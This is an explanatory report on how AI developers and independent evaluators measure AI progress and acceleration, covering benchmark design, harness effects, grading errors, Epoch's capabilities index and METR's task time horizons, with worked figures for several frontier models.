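# How AI developers measure AI progress and communicate its risks to the public

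## Who measures AI progress, and why risk warnings depend on it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms, also produce much of the evidence about how fast those models are improving. Their executives issue many of the best-known warnings about where this could lead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied both in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that safety work needed time to keep up. On 5 November outside reviewers from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The reviewers had worked on the company's internal data for about eleven weeks,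 according to the Utah broadcaster KSL.

The two events were more consistent than the headlines suggested. Amodei wanted a slowdown because progress was speeding up, and METR found that it was. But his readers had to take most of that on trust in September, and a good part of it even in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative. How much weight to give such a warning depends on who measured the progress and what they were able to see.

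### Capability, pace and danger

Discussions of "AI progress" tend to conflate three questions: how capable a model is, how fast capability is rising from one model to the next, and how much harm could follow. Testers have decent tools for measuring capability and less reliable ones for measuring how fast it is rising. They have some test results on potential harm but rely heavily on argument to assess it.

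The capabilities of AI models are usually compared using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Leading models went from about 75% correct in December 2024 to 85% by October 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. As the newsletter Understanding AI points out, most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Much paid work has none of these features, so a high score is direct evidence of ability on exam-like tasks but only indirect evidence of ability on other work.

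A clear measure of a model's capability may not show how dangerous the model is. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which leading models tried to reproduce real-world software security flaws by writing a working attack in a single attempt. Their success rate rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. The number of confirmed, previously unknown flaws that models discovered also rose, from seven for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 22 for its GPT-5. These are gains in ability, but they don't necessarily make a bank less safe, because its engineers can use the same model to find and fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it. The effect on safety depends on who has access to the model and how quickly defenders patch, and benchmark scores measure neither. Even with these results, Bengio and colleagues called the net effect on the balance between attack and defence unclear.

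In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections against their use in making biological weapons. The companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models posed this risk. A company may therefore announce stronger safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger, even if it has not measured one.

AI progress can be fast while current models still pose little catastrophic risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. A fast pace matters mainly for later models, because it leaves less time to test them and build defences. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made this point in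 his response to METR, writing that the rate of acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", KSL reported.

### Uplift, acceleration and recursive self-improvement

AI developers now use their own models to do AI research, and most of the debate about the pace of AI progress is about how much this helps. People confuse two quantities in this debate, uplift and acceleration. Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Acceleration is the ratio of the current rate of capability improvement to an earlier baseline rate.

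Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 20 on everything else: choosing experiments, waiting for them to run, and discussing the results. If an AI model makes the coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 22 hours, with two hours for coding and 20 for the rest. The researcher's uplift is 40 ÷ 22, or about 1.8, even though half of the job has sped up tenfold. Suppose also that only half of the company's progress comes from this kind of research, and the other half comes from adding computing power, which the model doesn't speed up. The company's rate of improvement then goes from 0.5 + 0.5 to 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.8), an acceleration of 1.4. These numbers are invented, and a real laboratory is more complicated. For example, each new gain may take more research than the last, in which case the same uplift would produce less acceleration. A company can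 also accelerate without any uplift by adding computing power faster than before.

Published figures shrink in much the same way as the measure broadens. In a July note on uplift among Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) examined what an eightfold rise in code output could imply. In one scenario, coding had to be at least 23 times as fast, but the researchers' overall uplift was only 2.75. In the autumn, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while METR used benchmark scores to estimate the company's acceleration at 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR treated the staff figure as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered informal polls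 with little effort and partly because individual uplift differs from company-wide acceleration.

Even for one person, uplift can mean a gain in speed or a gain in value. METR (2026) asked about the two separately in a survey of AI users published in May. Speed was the difference in how long tasks take, and value was what the respondents, their teams or their managers would find worth having. The gain in speed can be much larger than the gain in value when people use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

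Acceleration is a ratio, so it also depends on the baseline, and two honest analysts could report different figures for the same company in the same month. Infobae reported that METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. Anthropic's own safety policy uses a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research, according to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

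Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors, in its full form without any human involvement. Writers often use the phrase for something weaker. Amodei applies it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and in that sense, he says, it is starting to happen across the industry. The Indian Express reserves it for a system that develops its successor with no human intervention. By October 2026 that had not happened at Anthropic, where people still ran the research and used the models mostly as assistants. *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), from the American radio programme Marketplace, described a process in which AI "sort of builds itself leading to a rapid explosion in capabilities". That definition includes a forecast of an explosion, which follows only if each round of improvement brings the next one sooner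 and nothing else, such as chips or data, runs short.

### Who can see what

The people who measure or describe AI progress work from very different views of it.

| Who | What they can see | What they publish |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Unreleased models, training runs, computing budgets, internal logs, staff surveys | Benchmark scores, reports that accompany each model, periodic risk reports |
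| METR | Released models; some unreleased models and internal data, by agreement | Estimates of how long a task models can complete; reviews of company risk reports |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Released models and public scores | The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model estimated from many benchmarks |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Models that it can run on its own puzzles | Scores on its ARC-AGI benchmarks |
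| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Released models; some models before release, by agreement | Test results, especially on security |
| Stanford's AI Index and the International AI Safety Report | Mostly what others have published or supplied | Surveys of the whole field |
| Press and public | Products on sale, published documents, interviews | News and commentary |

Developers have by far the fullest view of AI progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists some of what a company holds back, including its internal tests of research skill, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff use the models. Anthropic had published summaries of the results. Unreleased models matter most. Infobae reported that Anthropic had put its acceleration at 1.7 in the report accompanying its Haiku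 5.5 model, and that METR arrived at 1.9 because it could add newer models that nobody outside had used. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's stronger claim that the acceleration shows up only when these internal models are included. That may go too far, since the economist Karthik Tadepalli went to public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result and came away convinced, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

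Outside evaluators need the cooperation of the companies they evaluate, and this limits them more than money does. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it discloses in *Featured Research* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free tokens for using them. An evaluator can test a released model even if the company dislikes the results, but it can test an unreleased model only by invitation and on the company's terms.

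The AI Index, an annual survey published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), draws heavily on data from others, including Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn and McKinsey. Its ninth edition, published in April 2026, covers topics from research and technical performance to medicine, law and public opinion. Academics make up most of its steering committee, alongside members from industry such as Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google. The editors call the Index independent, and they acknowledge in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* that "much data is produced by organizations with a stake in the technology's success". Industry made over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and the leading laboratories disclosed less about them than before. Almost all leading developers report capability scores, but their reporting on safety and fairness benchmarks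 is patchy, so the Index can document capability much better than danger, however neutral its editors are.

The International AI Safety Report has the narrower purpose of telling policymakers what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD back it. The first edition came out in January 2025. By October the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%, and Bengio and colleagues issued an interim update because yearly reports were no longer frequent enough. The report's broad backing makes it hard to dismiss as one company's opinion, but doesn't let its writers see what happens inside the companies.

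Governments differ in how much they can find out independently. Britain has its own testers in the AI Security Institute. In the United States, KSL reported, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, which leaves officials relying on the companies' accounts. Journalists rely on them too. In December 2025, the editor Shakeel Hashim observed in Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* that the year's largest gains were in coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision, which most reporters and policymakers had no reason to use. Several headlines can also come from a single piece of reporting. KSL's article on METR's findings shares most of its sentences with NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

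Reading the original documents helps only if the reader distinguishes capability from pace. In the report accompanying its Claude Mythos 5.2 model on 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the company's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. The next day, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met that threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the statements and concluded that they could both be true, because the first was about a single model and the second was about the expected course of Anthropic's research.

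### The measurer's stake

The developers with the best evidence also sell the product, compete with each other and lobby on the rules. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR's reviewers were at work, and a company whose product improves at double speed is attractive to investors. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of the share sale. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes the rules to suit itself. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of both hype and capture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he went on to propose principles for legislation that would bind both Anthropic and its rivals.

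A company can also gain from understating its progress. Anthropic had committed to having costly security and monitoring measures in place by the time AI doubled its pace of research, so admitting to the doubling means it has to fund them. In a statement that ETV Bharat printed in full, McCandlish gave a business reason for the redactions, that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and a safety reason, that disclosing them could show others how to go faster. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

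A figure can be weak without a motive behind it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The faults METR listed included a survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse.

Anthropic's August risk report shows why it would be a mistake to correct for all this by discounting every company claim as hype. The report said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, when METR ran the company's private numbers, it got a factor of 1.97.

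## How benchmark scores are made and combined into a trend

METR's estimate that Anthropic had nearly doubled its pace came from benchmark scores, as do most published figures on how fast AI is improving. To produce a score, people decide which tasks to set, which to keep secret, what software to put around the model, how much to spend running it, and what to count as a correct answer. Analysts then combine many scores into an index and draw a trend line through it. A mistake or change at any of these steps affects the trend line.

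### Writing the tasks and keeping some private

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI testing, points out that the tasks in a benchmark are meant to represent some wider task or ability. A set of software bugs represents software engineering, and a set of puzzles represents the ability to learn, only to the extent that the people who chose them can justify the choice.

The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Before the launch, the foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. People could solve all of the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among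 the players who finished it, and a model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline.

A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved half of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on this metric. A headline comparing a model's 38% with "humans solve 100%" would be comparing how efficiently the model used its moves with how many games humans can complete.

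If a benchmark's makers publish all its tasks, anyone can check them, but the tasks also end up in training data, and a model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Most makers compromise by publishing some tasks and holding back the rest. In the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic first wrote that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, an older ARC benchmark. In November 2025, it corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test puzzles, and it replaced its chart of public test scores with scores on the held-back "semi-private" set, which it had not trained on.

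It is harder to judge whether a test's problems have stayed secret when a developer pays for the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and has access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch holds some back. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 98% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier. OpenAI's access is not evidence that it trained on the problems, but a sceptic would want to see the model's score on the held-back problems and the scores of competitors that never had access to any of the problems.

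### The harness and the budget

A language model on its own only produces text. To have it play a game or repair a program, testers need a harness, which is software that gives the model the current state, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, each at six reasoning effort settings. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

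| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

Astra's best scores on the two harnesses, published on the same day, are 37 points apart. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with its reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The most expensive run scored only 35.2%, probably because a model that hasn't understood a game keeps making moves, and every move costs money.

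OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an official score of 7.8%, which OpenAI attributed partly to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to make sense of the game again on every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

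OpenAI recommends testing with the settings its customers get. ARC Prize wants to compare companies on equal terms, and it thinks a truly general system should manage with a minimal interface. Both approaches seem reasonable, since a buyer and a researcher tracking progress need different numbers.

ARC Prize now publishes both, with labels.

Comparing scores from the adapter with scores from the Standard harness can mislead. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had done so. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's models rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, which is still a very large gain for two months.

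Harness effects can be smaller. In July, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, which measures a model's progress in attacking a web browser's code by counting up to 16 "flags". Anthropic gave the model 300 turns and raised the time limit from five hours to twelve so that attempts would not run out of time. In a second version, the harness prompted the model to continue whenever it gave up with turns remaining. The average rose only from 9.62 flags to 10.14.

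### Grading the answers

Some graders reject good answers. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic of a customer who wants to change a basic economy ticket. The airline doesn't allow this, so the benchmark's correct answer is to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 found a legitimate way round the rule, which was to upgrade the cabin first and then change the flights. A grader that accepts only a refusal marks this down, and this will happen more often with more inventive models.

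When no fixed answer exists, testers often use a model as the judge. In ExploitGym, a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and a judge then checks that the attack used that flaw and not a different one. In Anthropic's runs, each model judged its own attacks. The benchmark's makers had validated this kind of judging against expert-reviewed cases, but a difference between two models' scores could still partly reflect differences in how they judge.

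The tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects and grades a model's fix by running tests on the repaired code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or one in six of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

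Flawed tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, but these errors don't simply cancel out. When a test rejects most correct repairs, the easiest way for a model to pass is to remember the original repair. A few extra points near the top of the scale may therefore reflect memory more than skill.

Anthropic nevertheless cited the saturation of SWE-bench in its June 2026 report on AI building itself, four months after the audit. The audit considerably weakens saturation as evidence of how good the models had become, but weakens it less as evidence that the benchmark had stopped being useful. Models could clearly solve most of the problems, and the test could no longer separate the best models, but the scores don't show how much of the last gains came from engineering ability.

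Epoch found a similar problem in FrontierMath. In June 2026 it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The best model had scored about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. Errors can't explain a score that low, because a perfect model would have scored close to 60% even if it had been marked wrong on every flawed problem. The errors matter more for mid-range scores, since a model stuck at 50% on the old version might have scored near the top of the new one. A trend line that combines old and new scores therefore partly reflects Epoch's corrections.

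### When a benchmark fills up

A benchmark is saturated once the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. This now happens quickly. Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 98% in 14 months. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, and the first model to reach the ceiling on the adapter came out in September. Anthropic dropped the security benchmark CyberGym in July because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score. It still reported ExploitBench, on which its strongest model captured 78% of the flags. By September OpenAI claimed 100% on ExploitBench for Astra, though the two companies may have run it differently.

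When models score near the top of a benchmark, developers can also lose a way to rule out danger. Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks for this purpose, because a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up AI research much. Claude Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so the company can no longer rely on failure to rule out danger. Passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because real research involves much that the tasks leave out. Anthropic says that its assessment now relies mainly on how the model performs in its staff's daily work. The blogger Zvi complained in his post *Claude Opus 5* that the company was "going on vibes" and showed no sign of fixing this.

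Some tasks have no maximum score, so models cannot saturate them by reaching it. In one of Anthropic's tasks, a model must speed up a piece of code, and a 300-fold speed-up corresponds to 40 hours of human work. Claude Mythos 5 reached 431-fold and Opus 5 reached 449-fold, but it is unclear how much that difference matters.

Saturation also distorts trends. If one model scores 96% and its successor scores 98%, the successor appears barely better, even if it is far more capable. Testers can switch to a harder benchmark, but then the old series ends and a new one begins near zero. Epoch's index is an attempt to address this problem.

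### Turning many benchmarks into one number

The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the five authors work there. They assume that each model has a single ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is then

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

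The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how sharply the score changes around that point, and it is low for benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions.

On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, a model with an ability of 150 is ten points above the difficulty, so x is 1 and the expected score is 73%. At 160 the score is 88%, at 170 it is 95%, and at 180 it is 98%. Each step is the same gain in ability, but the first adds 15 percentage points to the score and the last adds only three, which is how saturation appears in the formula. On a test with 43 problems, three percentage points is about one problem.

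The same formula lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an older model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, both with a slope of 0.1. Its ability must be 20 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the second's, so the hard benchmark is 30 points harder. A newer model, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 73%, so its ability is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty and 20 points above the older model's ability. With enough overlaps like this, a computer can place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, and looked for the values that best reproduced those scores.

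The analysts choose where the scale starts and how large a unit is, because the benchmark scores don't determine either. On the published index, they set Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model at 160 is therefore above GPT-5 by half the gap between those two models, and 160 has no meaning beyond such comparisons.

The index has the same problems as the benchmarks it combines. Epoch runs some of them itself under consistent conditions, but it takes other scores from outside sources, which generally don't use the same harness for every model. Mathematics and reasoning probably have too much weight. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would about double its weight.

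Describing each model by a single ability is also a simplification. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted there. Still, the formula predicts most scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average.

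### Reading a change of pace

To measure the pace of progress, analysts usually keep only the models that were the best in the world when they came out, plot their scores against their release dates and fit a straight line. To look for a change of pace, they fit two lines that meet at a break and compare the slopes. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the break, which fell in April 2024. Ability grew by 0.352 of their units per year before the break and by 0.689 per year afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. Epoch's analysis of the published index, with data up to December 2025, also found that growth was about 90% faster after April 2024.

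That result deserves some caution, because when the researchers ran their detector on invented histories in which progress never sped up, it raised a false alarm in 38% of them on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, not as proof. In this case there is other evidence of a speed-up, since the length of tasks that models can complete also began to grow faster in 2024.

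The estimated size of the change depends on how one fits the trend lines. In September 2026 Epoch AI separated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, from the rest. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. The reasoning line also starts nearly five points above the other, a one-time jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. A single continuous line with a change in slope counts that jump as part of the faster yearly gain.

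The public index has shown no further break in the trend since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of roughly 16 points a year. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, projected a score of 165.3 for Astra's launch date, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's score was slightly above the line and well within the range.

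ARC Prize, however, called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". Both descriptions can be right, because a benchmark with a steep slope turns a modest gain in ability into a large gain in score. GPT-5.6 Sol has an ECI of 161, six points below Astra. If ARC-AGI-3 had a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 166, the formula would give Sol about 8% and Astra about 62%, almost exactly their scores on the Standard harness. These values were chosen to fit the two scores, so the match is not evidence about ARC-AGI-3 itself, but the example shows that a very large gain on one benchmark is compatible with steady progress on an index of many.

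### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, and reports it in its system cards. The AECI uses Epoch's method with Anthropic's internal benchmark results, and it includes models the company hasn't released. According to hugobowne's summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect these to Epoch's public data, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

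Outsiders don't know exactly what the internal benchmarks contain. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's index, the AECI, has more coding and more tasks that require a model to act independently over many steps, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's index. If he is right, the AECI is the better guide to whether AI can speed up AI research. But nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce it, and a company is likely to improve fastest at whatever it tests every day.

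Anthropic checks for acceleration by splitting the trend line at an earlier model and dividing the slope after the split by the slope before it. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio depended on where the line was split. With the split at Claude Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the split at Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months later, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the change would last.

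Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, and its system card put it about one point above the old trend line, compared with almost six points for Mythos Preview. In July Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at 162.1, with a 95% range from 158.0 to 167.3, and Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3. It saw no change in slope beyond the one at Mythos Preview but called the evidence inconclusive. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 then reported the acceleration of 1.7 that METR later raised to 1.9.

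The spread between 1.86 and 4.28 shows how much the choice of break matters when there are few models. Mythos Preview was the only model after Opus 4.6 on the later line. If Anthropic had announced it two months later, that line would have been about half as steep. Todd notes that the date is debatable and that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, or three counting the time until a full release.

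Anthropic also calculates the ratio only from what it calls frontier models. It left out Opus 5, which had the highest score it had ever measured. That decision is defensible, because the lead over Mythos 5 was far too small to be meaningful. Opus 5 came out weeks after Mythos 5 and scored about the same, so including it would probably have lowered the ratio. Old scores also change, because Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, though it says these changes are well within its margins of error.

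Todd also reports that Anthropic may have fixed the scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making its scores too high. The July system card names the June 2024 version, which Epoch also uses. Such a mistake would make comparisons with Epoch's scores unreliable, but it would not change the acceleration figure, because that figure is a ratio of two slopes and shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves it the same.

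A more serious objection is that the AECI trend follows a single company. A developer that starts behind its competitors and catches up must improve faster than the field, even if the field isn't accelerating. Epoch AI's public scores suggest that Anthropic did this. In August 2025 its best model was more than five points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 its Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of any released model. Over those ten months Anthropic gained points at a rate of about 21 a year, compared with about 15 for the frontier as a whole.

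Whether a model is above or below the trend can depend on which models the trend line is drawn through. Anthropic drew the line in its chart through its own models from before Mythos Preview, and Opus 5 is above it. Epoch AI drew its line through the best reasoning models from every company. Opus 5 scored 161.6 on Epoch's index, about two points below that line for its release date.

Neither line shows what caused a change. Todd thought Mythos Preview's lead might have come from an unusually large increase in computing power, which Anthropic could not repeat every few months. He pointed out that the model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. An index records such a gain the same way as one that came from AI doing the research.

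## How long a task an AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in hours of skilled human work. This is easier to grasp than a score on Epoch's index, and companies, forecasters and officials cite the time horizon more than most other measures. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours refers to the person's working time, not the model's. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

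### From tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and security. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program to do it. The longest take up to 30 hours. Software scores every task.

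The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, doing the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

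Each model attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a falling curve to each model's results:

success rate = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic function that Epoch uses. A computer picks the values of h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the success rate is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Each task in a large group of similar tasks counts for less, so that one kind of problem doesn't dominate the result.

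Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers determine the whole curve. With base-2 logarithms, β is the slope per doubling of task length. The function σ gives 80% when its input is 1.39, and 27 minutes is 3.42 doublings below 289 minutes, so β is 1.39 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41. A two-hour task is 1.27 doublings below the 50% horizon, so the input is 0.41 × 1.27, or about 0.51, which gives a predicted success rate of 63%.

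| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The curve is so flat that a small error in the success rates changes the estimated horizon a lot. METR's 95% interval for this model ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), one of its main authors said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

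A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may consistently succeed at some of them and consistently fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks a model can do will therefore get much better results than the horizon suggests.

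### How fast the horizon grows

METR fits its trend line much as Epoch does, but to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger suite of 228 tasks. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

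| Models covered | Published | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| 2019 to 2025 | January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to 2025 | January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Recent models, end date not given | June 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold |

A doubling time is hard to use unless readers know what period its data covers. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. From there, models would reach a working month, or 167 hours, in the spring of 2028 if the horizon doubled every 207 days, in about May 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days.

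Part of the speed-up in the January figures came from the new tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, although mostly the same models were measured on both. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

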